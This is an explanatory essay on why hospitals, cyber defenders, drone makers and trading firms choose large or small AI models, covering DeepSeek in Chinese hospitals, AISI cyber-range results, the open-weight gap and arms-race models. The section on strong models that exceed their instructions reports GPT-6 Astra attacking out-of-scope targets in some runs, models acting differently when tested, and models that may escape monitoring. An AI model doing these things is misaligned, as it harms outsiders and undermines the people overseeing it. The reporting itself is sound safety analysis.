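AI servers usually hold eight cards. Ctyun, the cloud business of China Telecom, offered machines with eight Huawei cards of 64 gigabytes each. That makes 512 gigabytes, too little for the full R1 at 8 bits, and Ctyun listed the full model only for packages of two or more machines. Eight of Nvidia's A100 cards, in the larger 80-gigabyte version, come to 640 gigabytes and also fall short. Yet three neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, wrote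 that eight A100s were enough. They could be right if the hospital compresses the model further. At 4 bits per parameter it needs about 336 gigabytes and fits on either machine. (Lv and colleagues list 160 gigabytes for the full model, which would leave less than two bits per parameter and is probably a mistake.)

In March 2025 Lenovo announced a single server with 768 gigabytes of memory that could run the full model, according to Readhub's *联想:AI 服务器首次实现低于 1TB 本地部署 DeepSeek 满血大模型* (2025). At 8 bits, the model leaves 97 gigabytes for all simultaneous users' conversations. Most Chinese chips did not support R1's 8-bit number format, according to the investment bank CICC in Yicai Global's *CICC*. At 16 bits, the full model takes 1,342 gigabytes, or three of Ctyun's eight-card machines.

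"671B" in a hospital's announcement could mean one server or three, and a compressed or uncompressed model. Compression can also reduce accuracy. When hospitals were buying, it was unclear how much accuracy R1 would lose from it, as *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* pointed out.

Five out of six probably overstates how common the full model was, even among the leading hospitals, because a hospital that has paid for the biggest version has more reason to mention its size. Eleven of the 17 leading hospitals gave no size, so the real number could be from 5 to 16. Seven of the other ten hospitals were grade-A tertiary hospitals, including both that ran the full model, so this was not a group of small hospitals. Of the three lower-grade hospitals, two ran the 70-billion version and one the 32-billion version, so model size did not closely follow hospital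 grade. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that builds medical AI with hospitals, though the paper recommends distilled models for ordinary hospitals and advises some regional ones to wait.

The wider market leaned towards the cheaper versions. Many buyers wanted an "all-in-one machine", a server that arrives with the model installed. More than 30 Chinese manufacturers were making them by March 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech firms from Huawei to Inspur push 'all-in-one' DeepSeek AI servers*. By May there were over 100 kinds, and prices differed a hundredfold between full and distilled versions, according to Liang's *China's AI appliance chaos*. But the full version was selling poorly, and sellers were competing for scattered orders of low-end and mid-range machines, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Leiphone that Jeffrey Ding translated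 for his newsletter ChinAI as *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*.

Ding adds in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* that only one leading manufacturer in the report had any repeat sales, and those were two machines sold to a research institute. Sellers also said that a machine might not serve enough people at once in a large hospital, and that small hospitals' computer systems were often too old to connect to one. The first problem arises because a model that nearly fills a server's memory leaves little room for users. The report covers all kinds of buyers, so it doesn't contradict the hospital survey. A few rich hospitals could have bought the full model while most of the market bought something smaller.

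### What drove the choice

Data privacy and free weights are the best-documented reasons for choosing DeepSeek. Thirty-seven of the 58 deployments ran on the hospital's own systems, and the location of the rest wasn't disclosed. Lv and colleagues attribute the preference for local machines partly to policy requirements and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from patient records. A hospital with those constraints can't easily use ChatGPT or Gemini, which run on their suppliers' computers. But it can download R1, and the licence lets it use and modify the model for free. Chang and colleagues count this among DeepSeek's main attractions.

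These causes also help explain the model sizes. The weights are free at any size, but the hospital has to buy the hardware, so its budget limits what it can run. The timing is harder to explain, because Alibaba and Meta had published open weights before R1. On 14 February 2025, Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) reported that hospitals and regulators still doubted whether medical AI was accurate or worth the money. R1 was unusually good at reasoning for a free model, and it was famous. DeepSeek's app had over 190 million monthly users by March, according to Wang and Zhou.

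The government also encouraged hospitals to use AI, though some accounts exaggerate this. In November 2024, the National Health Commission and two other agencies published a guide to 84 uses of AI in health care. One widely read article claimed that the commission had ordered every tertiary hospital to integrate AI by 2025, but Wang and Zhou found no basis for this. The guide may well have made managers more interested in AI, but it came out before R1 and lists uses rather than models, so it can't explain why a hospital would want a model with 671 billion parameters instead of one with 32 billion.

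The evidence for rivalry is weaker. Jiang and colleagues write that social media put pressure on hospitals to adopt DeepSeek quickly "to avoid being perceived as technologically backward", but they take this from an earlier commentary and did not measure it. The adoption of DeepSeek by thirty-three hospitals in a month is consistent both with imitation and with each hospital deciding independently after the same free model came out. Telling the two apart would require checking whether a hospital became more likely to adopt after a neighbour or a similarly ranked hospital did, or reading the minutes of the meetings where managers decided.

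Some indirect evidence suggests that prestige influences which model hospitals choose. According to The Wire China, AI companies often offer their services to leading hospitals for free so that they can show off these "clients" to hospitals that will pay. If that happened with DeepSeek, a famous hospital's use of a large model may reflect the supplier's marketing more than the hospital's needs. Ding's newsletter describes early buyers at state-owned firms and local governments as wanting to "check a box" and brag that they had adopted DeepSeek, without working out whether the full or the distilled version was better value. Hospitals may have behaved the same way, but that is a guess.

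In a newer survey, *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) questioned 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions. About 43% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, yet 80% of all respondents had never used it to help write clinical records. Even if everyone who had used it this way worked at an institution that had deployed it, about half of the respondents at those institutions had not. The researchers recruited through professional networks and online platforms, so the sample may not be typical, and some people may use DeepSeek only for other tasks. Still, the low use is what one would expect if some hospitals bought the model mainly to have it.

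Prestige doesn't necessarily favour the largest model, either. Chinese sellers call the full R1 the "full-blooded" version, which makes a distilled one sound second-rate. But 32 of the 58 announcements named DeepSeek without saying which version the hospital ran. A hospital that wants to look modern can get most of the publicity from the name while running the 32-billion-parameter version at perhaps a tenth of the cost. Imitation may therefore better explain why so many hospitals chose DeepSeek than which size they chose.

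Stock-market interest is the least certain cause. On 12 February 2025 Sansure Biotech, a listed diagnostics company, announced that it had connected its gene-sequencing system to DeepSeek, according to Caixin. A company may hope such news will lift its share price, but there is no evidence that this was Sansure's motive. Leading public hospitals have no shares, so the stock market could affect them only through their suppliers.

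### The warning and the case for speed

In spring 2025, researchers in China published a commentary in the American medical journal JAMA that called the adoption of DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". They warned that the model's plausible but false answers could create "substantial clinical risk", as Shen reported. Some doctors would trust the model too much, while careful ones would have to check its answers under time pressure. The researchers also warned that many hospitals lack the means to secure a model they run themselves.

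One of the researchers, the ophthalmologist Wong Tien Yin, told The Wire China he feared that tragic accidents would make people lose trust in medical language models and set the field back by years. This is a shared hazard, as in the two-agency example, because a careless hospital would also harm the careful ones. Legal liability might make each hospital pay for more of the harm caused by its own mistakes. Wang and Zhou argue that after a misdiagnosis involving a locally installed DeepSeek, the hospital and its doctors would more likely be liable than the product's maker. When they searched China's public court records in 2025, they found no disputes over medical AI software, so liability was still untested as a deterrent.

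The case for adopting AI quickly is strong where doctors are scarce or poorly trained. A 2020 study in The Lancet found that as few as a fifth of village clinicians could recognise unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition, and fewer than half of those prescribed the right treatment. In another study, Ernie Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, diagnosed asthma and unstable angina correctly 77% of the time, compared with 25% for physicians in the small city of Luohe. But it also ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable drugs at alarming rates.

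Wong thinks China needs medical AI, but he objects to the lack of testing. A model that is right 77% of the time would greatly help a clinician who is right 25% of the time, but a specialist who is right 90% of the time would do worse by deferring to it. The first wave of adoption mostly reached the specialists. The top 100 hospitals have some of the best doctors in the country, while the clinics with the most to gain have less money and older computers. The shortage of doctors is a good reason to adopt AI quickly in villages, but it doesn't justify skipping tests at a leading hospital in Beijing.

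### From R1 to late 2026

The hardware problem has eased since then. DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei so that V4, released in April 2026, would run on Huawei's Ascend chips (Fortune, 2026). The July update of V4-Flash is a 167-gigabyte download (Willison, 2026), about a quarter of what the full R1 needs at 8 bits. Either that file or the main parameters of its larger successor, V4.1-Flash, would fit on one of the eight-card Huawei machines that were too small for R1. A hospital with a single server therefore no longer has to choose between a distilled model and a heavily compressed one. However, the surveys of model versions date from 2025, so they can't show how many hospitals have replaced R1 or whether they tested the replacement.

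Having a large model quickly stopped setting a hospital apart. By 30 April 2025, 98 of the top 100 hospitals had announced introducing one, from DeepSeek or another developer, according to AFPBB News' *【中国・新フロンティア】読影支援や遠隔診療で活躍*. Some of the prestige may since have shifted to hospitals that build their own. In Shanghai, doctors at East Hospital led the development of Med-Go, which 46 community health centres and more than 30 other major hospitals now use, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026). West China Hospital in Chengdu has combined more than 10 general models with over 50 specialised ones. Duan Tao, who runs East Hospital's AI centre, sees more promise in tools for specific clinical tasks than in another general-purpose model. If other hospitals agree, competition will favour models suited to those tasks, and total size will matter less.

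Regulations from 2022 still treat AI as an assistant and forbid it to replace a doctor or generate prescriptions automatically. In March 2025 a group of legal, ethical and medical experts published a consensus on DeepSeek that called for three assessments before deployment, covering clinical needs, data and infrastructure, and legal and ethical risks. As Wang and Zhou summarise them, none specifically tests how often the model is right. The consensus is an industry guideline rather than a law, and it appeared after most of the 58 deployments. Jiang and colleagues found that binding rules apply mainly to the companies that supply AI and place few direct demands on the hospitals that use it.

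In October 2025, five national agencies issued guidance that set a goal of bringing AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment to practically all primary care institutions by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Some doctors remain wary, including the head of a national infectious disease centre in Shanghai, who in January 2026 opposed building AI fully into medical records systems because trainees who rely on it too early may never learn to judge its answers.

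Hospitals have adopted DeepSeek's models much faster than researchers have gathered evidence about their effects on patients. A 2026 scoping review led by Zhang found that DeepSeek's performance in medical studies was variable but often competitive with that of proprietary models, and that false answers remained a problem. The large gains that hospitals report are mostly in time saved. West China Hospital says its documentation tool produced 1.1 million records in 2025 and saved doctors more than 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes a record. That saving is valuable if the figure is right, but it doesn't show whether the records were accurate or whether patients did better.

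Some local health authorities report medical results. Beijing's health authority says a kidney disease model at 53 community institutions raised the early-warning rate by 15% and the treatment rate by 10%, according to OhmyNews' *중국 병원에 들어간 AI, 의사와 치료사를 대신할까*. In Wuxi, where AI helped select people for cancer screening, officials found liver and lung cancer at much higher rates than in the general population. But screening high-risk people should find more cancer per person whether software or a paper questionnaire selects them. To credit the AI, the city would need to compare it with an older selection method.

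## Access to the strongest models for cyber defence

An opponent's model matters in cyber security, whereas a hospital's diagnoses don't get worse when the hospital next door buys a better one. A bank and the criminals who want to break into it can search the same software for the same flaws. Criminals who find a flaw first can exploit it until someone notices, but they gain nothing from finding one the bank has already fixed. A small lead in the search can therefore decide who benefits, which makes cyber defence the clearest case for choosing the strongest model available.

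In cyber defence, users may have little choice of model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept the full cyber abilities of their strongest models from most customers. By contrast, the Pentagon turned down a supplier, and Chinese hospitals could download any version of DeepSeek they could afford to run.

### From three runs in ten to every run

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

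In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results in May for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for that range.

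| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
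| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the gap between 3 and 6 could be luck. (AISI had first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.) The newer Mythos also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site that the April version had failed to solve, which is better evidence that it was stronger.

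An attacker gains more by going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding than by raising the success rate from 30% to 60%. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. At 60%, the chance is 99%. But this assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real security team might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out.

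Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Even a small company could afford either sum, so price does not keep it from using such a model.

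The result needs several qualifications. AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, and no security team was watching the network. A set-up error also started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. In tests by the company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra consistently found serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Many real networks are less secure than that. Peter Haigh, the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

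These tests measure attack, so they bear only indirectly on defence. A defender can use the same skills to look for weaknesses before an attacker does. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers had frontier models search their research platform for errors in its cloud settings. But none of the ranges compares defending with the strongest model to defending with a weaker one, so they can't show how much safer the stronger model would make an organisation.

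### A lead of four to seven months

Attackers who can't get a restricted model can download an open-weight one. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each measuring a specific skill, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. Despite its size, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for cyber work even when it came out.

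Other testers broadly agree, though their estimates of the gap differ. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to a closed model released six months earlier. The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep rated it on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The firms' results don't necessarily contradict AISI's, because a model can be good at finding vulnerabilities and still get stuck partway through a 32-step attack.

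The open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length run on an AISI range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro failed by chance, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders who have the strongest closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similar model without safeguards. A software company that ships updates every week can release many fixes in that time, but a power station that stops for maintenance once a year may not be able to install any. The gap may also change. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos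 and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December the NCSC expected open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

Waiting is risky if attackers' models keep improving at the recent rate. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that rate. The estimate is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Still, an organisation that reviews its security once a year could be preparing for a much weaker attacker than the one it will face. The NCSC advises treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

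### Who could use Mythos and Astra

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) notes that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it was too powerful for general release. Anthropic launched a cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, at the same time and limited the model to a small group. Governments wanted to check the company's claims independently, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and AISI got early access to do so.

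While Mythos remained restricted, the public soon gained access to a similar model. By 1 May anyone could use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming interface, as bayesiansapien's *UK AISI* (2026), a personal news summary, noted. AISI's results put GPT-5.5 close to the April version of Mythos. A developer that restricts its own model therefore can't, by itself, keep that level of capability from the public for long.

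OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September but restricted its cyber functions. It had rated the model's cyber abilities "critical" because Astra could break out of a web browser's protective barriers and take full control of a hardened operating system. Separate filters blocked dangerous cyber requests, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, including some requests with legitimate uses. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has similar limits, and users who want more of its cyber functions must pass an additional security check, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

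Two companies can therefore buy the same model and get different capabilities. A request to find a way into a server looks much the same whether it comes from the server's owner or a thief, so a filter that stops the thief will also stop an owner who hasn't passed the check. A large bank with a security department can probably prove its identity easily, but a small water company may not have anyone to fill in the forms, even though its failure could harm more people.

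A bank without access to restricted models may still have a stronger model than criminals who rely on open-weight ones, if it uses the public version of a newer closed model and the filters allow the work. For tests that the filters block, the bank can download GLM-5.2, which Graphistry recommended for work close to frontier level. Lacking access is riskier for an organisation that faces a hostile state, because a state may steal a restricted model or develop its own.

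Many of the measures the NCSC recommends don't need a frontier model. It advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix flaws within hours rather than days, replace passwords with passkeys where possible, and take offline any old systems they can't update or monitor. Haigh stressed that none of this is new. An organisation that hasn't taken these steps would probably gain more from them than from access to Mythos.

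### The arms-race ratio

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) formally models this rivalry as attackers and defenders deciding how much AI to deploy, not as developers racing to build it. Its arms-race ratio compares how much an extra unit of AI helps each side. If the ratio is above 1, the attacker's extra unit raises the chance of a break-in by more than the defender's lowers it, and if it is below 1, the defender's has the larger effect.

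At the start, before either side has deployed AI, the ratio is:

*R* = (*α* × *N*^*ρ*) / (*δ* × *s* × (1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)))

Here *α* is how much AI strengthens attacks, and *N* is the number of attack surfaces, the separate places where an attacker could get in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. The defender's AI has effectiveness *δ*, and *s* is how much security information the defender collects and can process. The exponent *ρ* is how thinly the defender must spread that capacity as surfaces multiply, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the capacity is divided equally among them). The parameter *γ* is how much a warning on one surface helps detect attacks on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

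Take a company with ten surfaces, *s* = 4 and *ρ* = 1. The numbers are invented.

| Attacker's AI (*α*) | Defender's AI (*δ*) | Links between warnings (*γ*) | Ratio *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the first row the ratio is (2 × 10) / (1 × 4 × 1), or 5. Doubling the effectiveness of the defender's AI halves the ratio, but the attacker still has the advantage. Connecting the warning systems halfway lowers the ratio more, because it multiplies the information available on each surface by 5.5. With the original AI, the ratio falls below 1 when *γ* is above 0.44.

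The last two rows show why access still matters. When the attacker's AI becomes twice as potent, the ratio rises to 1.8, and the defender needs an equally large improvement to get back to 0.9. If both sides upgrade, neither gains, as expected of a positional advantage. A developer's restriction gives the attacker the edge if it holds back only the defender, but if it holds back both, *α* stays at 2 and the defender is no worse off than before. So whether restricted release helps defence depends largely on how many attackers it stops.

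The ratio also changes as the two sides invest. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet, so the more AI a company has deployed, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it. Bono calls the resulting loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. Defenders can reduce it by attacking their own systems to find flaws, but they can't eliminate it. An attacker can use a flaw at once, while a defender has to repair it without breaking anything else or interrupting service. A stronger model finds flaws faster, but an organisation that takes three months to install each fix will benefit much less.

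Bono finds that, under certain conditions, attackers and defenders reach the same long-run balance no matter who starts first. A late defender suffers more break-ins in the meantime but doesn't end up permanently behind. That weakens the case for haste, though perhaps less than it seems to, because Bono's players choose general levels of AI and the model doesn't include a race to find one particular flaw. If such a flaw lets an attacker destroy a bank's records, the harm to the bank is serious even if the long-run balance is unchanged.

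Banks compete with each other on defence as well as with attackers, because an attacker who finds one bank too well defended may turn to another. Each bank therefore has a reason to stay better defended than its competitors, even if the total number of attacks stays the same. Bono argues that this leads companies to spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing warnings, which would help them all. He bases this argument on his model but doesn't derive it formally. But a bank's spending also protects its competitors if its AI model finds a flaw in software that every bank uses and the supplier fixes it.

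In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), argue that institutions whose AI agents run on the same model become a common target. Suppose an attack on the model costs 10 to develop and yields 1 from each bank that uses it. The attack is worth developing if 20 banks use the model, but not if five do. Adding more banks doesn't spread the risk, because the same flaw affects them all. If a developer gave every major bank the same restricted model, each bank might be better protected against ordinary attacks, but the banking system might be more exposed to a single large one.

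Nagaraj and Lee also trust detection less than Bono does. In their model, a defender has to keep improving its detection to keep up with attackers, whereas removing a dangerous function protects against attackers of any strength. They conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but they assume nobody can intercept the harmful action in time. Their work is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. Bono's shared warnings would be more useful where a break-in takes days and someone can stop it halfway. For a system that could fail disastrously in seconds, disconnecting it, as the NCSC advises, is safer than relying on any model.

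### Strong models that exceed their instructions

A more capable model can also do more damage without being told to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in simulations AISI ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed harmful attacks on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

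OpenAI reports the opposite pattern in its own tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding gives a model fewer opportunities to attack, and a count of completed attacks depends on skill as well as willingness, since a weaker model may try and fail. Both organisations also warn that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

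Most customers use the model with its safeguards on, so the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how often the public version would do this. It is more relevant to vetted defenders, who get the model's cyber functions with fewer restrictions and are also the users most likely to let it work inside an important network.

If the model attacks an outsider, much of the harm falls on someone who had no say in choosing it. A bank that weighs only its own risk may therefore still prefer the stronger model, as in the first version of the two-agency example. The bank could limit the danger by letting the model search an isolated copy of its network and having its staff make the repairs. AISI expects that isolation and monitoring may be needed in addition to OpenAI's safeguards, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping.

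## Drones and trading, where speed and cost favour small models

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete AISI's hardest cyber range, and an attacker can often wait that long for a good answer. A drone that loses contact with its pilot just before impact has only seconds left, and trading firms win and lose races by millionths of a second. Fierce competition in both fields pushes rivals towards small models, because a better answer is worth little if it comes too late or costs too much to use in large numbers.

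### Guidance under jamming

In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals to cut enemy drones off from their pilots and from satellite navigation. A drone guided by a model in a distant data centre would lose that guidance when jammed. Even with a working link, delay would be a problem, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels almost 8 metres in the 277 milliseconds that DeepSeek's service typically takes to produce its first token. The guidance software therefore has to run on the drone itself, on a light, cheap computer that uses little power.

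A small model can do this because the task is narrow. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, notes that machine learning is easier to put on drones when a model has one predictable task and needs little processing power or memory. Its examples include navigating without GPS, recognising images and homing in on a target.

Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock, described in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The pilot marks a target on the video feed, and the software tracks it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on towards the target. The Hornet attack drone needs this even though it communicates through Starlink satellites, because a steep dive can point its antenna away from them. The Fourth Law sells target lock as an add-on module, the TFL-1, which fits several kinds of drone.

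Russia's V2U drone does more by itself. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for targets and choose among them (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). It navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*).

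The table lists weapons whose onboard computers are publicly known. All four Russian weapons contain a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer made for robots and similar devices. The details of the last four weapons in the table come, in order, from Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) and IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

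| Weapon or drone | Used by | Onboard computer | Task of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U | Russia | Jetson Orin in a Chinese minicomputer | finds and selects targets, navigates by terrain |
| Shahed MS001 | Russia | Jetson Orin | recognises objects |
| Upgraded Geran-2 | Russia | Jetson | probably recognises targets and steers the final approach |
| S-71 Monochrome missile | Russia | Jetson Orin | unknown |
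| Ghost Dragon (reconnaissance) | Ukraine | 1-gigahertz Arm processor | navigates by landmarks |

Most of the evidence about the Russian weapons comes from Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral. A Jetson also shows only what a weapon could run, and Ukrainian intelligence carefully says that the one in the missile may indicate the use of AI. The evidence is stronger for the drone described in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), because investigators found both a Jetson and object-recognition software in the wreckage.

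A chip is easier to identify than the size of the model that ran on it, but the chip's memory sets an upper limit on that size. A computer with 8 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 16 billion parameters at half a byte each, with no room left for anything else. The main parameters of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash need 276 gigabytes. Drone models probably have far fewer than 16 billion parameters, since common object-detection models have only millions.

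The software that Katola describes was unencrypted, so the investigators could read it. If an army puts a model on a drone, the enemy could recover the model when the drone comes down. That is another reason not to put a frontier model on board, because the army would lose much more than if the enemy recovered a small object detector.

### What a better computer has to earn

The Jetson module in the V2U costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. Suppose that a drone without a module costs $500 and hits its target 20% of the time under jamming. Each hit then costs $2,500 on average. The module raises the drone's price to $749, so it pays for itself if the hit rate rises above 30%. If the army installed a $2,000 computer with a larger model, the drone would cost $2,500 and would have to hit every time to match the cost per hit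 of the drone without a module.

Apart from the $249, these numbers are invented, but they show why an army that fights with large numbers of cheap drones would want a small model. A larger model may be more accurate, but it has to raise accuracy by a bigger factor than it raises the drone's price. That is much easier on an expensive weapon. A $2,000 computer adds only 0.4% to the cost of a $500,000 missile, so even a slight gain in accuracy would justify it. A shortage of trained pilots would also favour the better computer, because hits per pilot would then matter more than hits per dollar.

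The calculation also leaves out strikes on the wrong people. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error and endanger civilians or friendly forces. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman adds that the software matches camera images with stored examples but doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. With target lock, a person has already chosen the target, and the model only has to follow it for the last few seconds. A model of the same size that chooses its own targets can make much worse mistakes.

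It's unclear how consistently Ukraine leaves the choice of targets to people. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that people still play a significant part in all the systems in use, especially in choosing targets. But UNN quotes the view that AI helps select targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units show publicly. Both could be right if a person chooses the area or type of target and the drone picks the individual vehicle.

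Larger models are more useful away from the aircraft, where planners and intelligence analysts have more time and a reliable power supply. The American military's use of Claude in the Iran war and the Pentagon's planned Agent Network are examples. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that a long war could push weakened states to use AI in place of people for intelligence, coordination and decisions. It also predicts that war would encourage hasty deployment if safety measures make a system slower or less capable. It calls both effects plausible but dependent on circumstances, partly because armies also want predictable systems. The same war may therefore favour small models on drones and large, hastily tested ones at headquarters.

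### Races over the same information

According to the Ukrainian general who described the MS001, its parts include field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits an engineer can configure for a particular task. Trading firms use the same kind of chip for their fastest decisions and put their servers in the exchange's data centre. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a faster AI processor, gives the speed record as 13.9 nanoseconds, measured from the last bit of market data needed for a decision to the first bit of the order.

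These firms compete at latency arbitrage, which means profiting from an outdated price before anyone else can. Suppose a trader has offered to sell a share for £10.00 when a related price jumps, making the share worth £10.02. Everyone can see the jump, so the trader rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins, even if the next is only a microsecond behind.

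Budish and two co-authors modelled this race in 2015. In their model, the profit exists even if all firms see the news at the same moment and use identical technology, because one message still has to come first. Each firm has a reason to pay for a little more speed, but if all of them become faster by the same amount, none gains an advantage, so the spending is largely wasted from society's point of view. Traders who expect to lose some of these races also offer investors worse prices to cover their losses.

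Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) later measured the races in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Most market data omit failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. The study used every message, including the failures, for the 350 largest British shares on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. On average, each of the top 100 shares had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in the top 100 shares.

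The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82% of the races. The economists define these opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that capturing them is mainly a matter of speed, so a larger model would add very little.

A different market rule would change which model is worth using. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at once, so traders compete on price. If the interval were one second, a firm could usually spend 50 milliseconds on a better forecast without losing to one that answered in 50 nanoseconds. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without latency arbitrage would reduce the trading cost that comes from the gap between buying and selling prices by 17%.

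### The models that trading firms use

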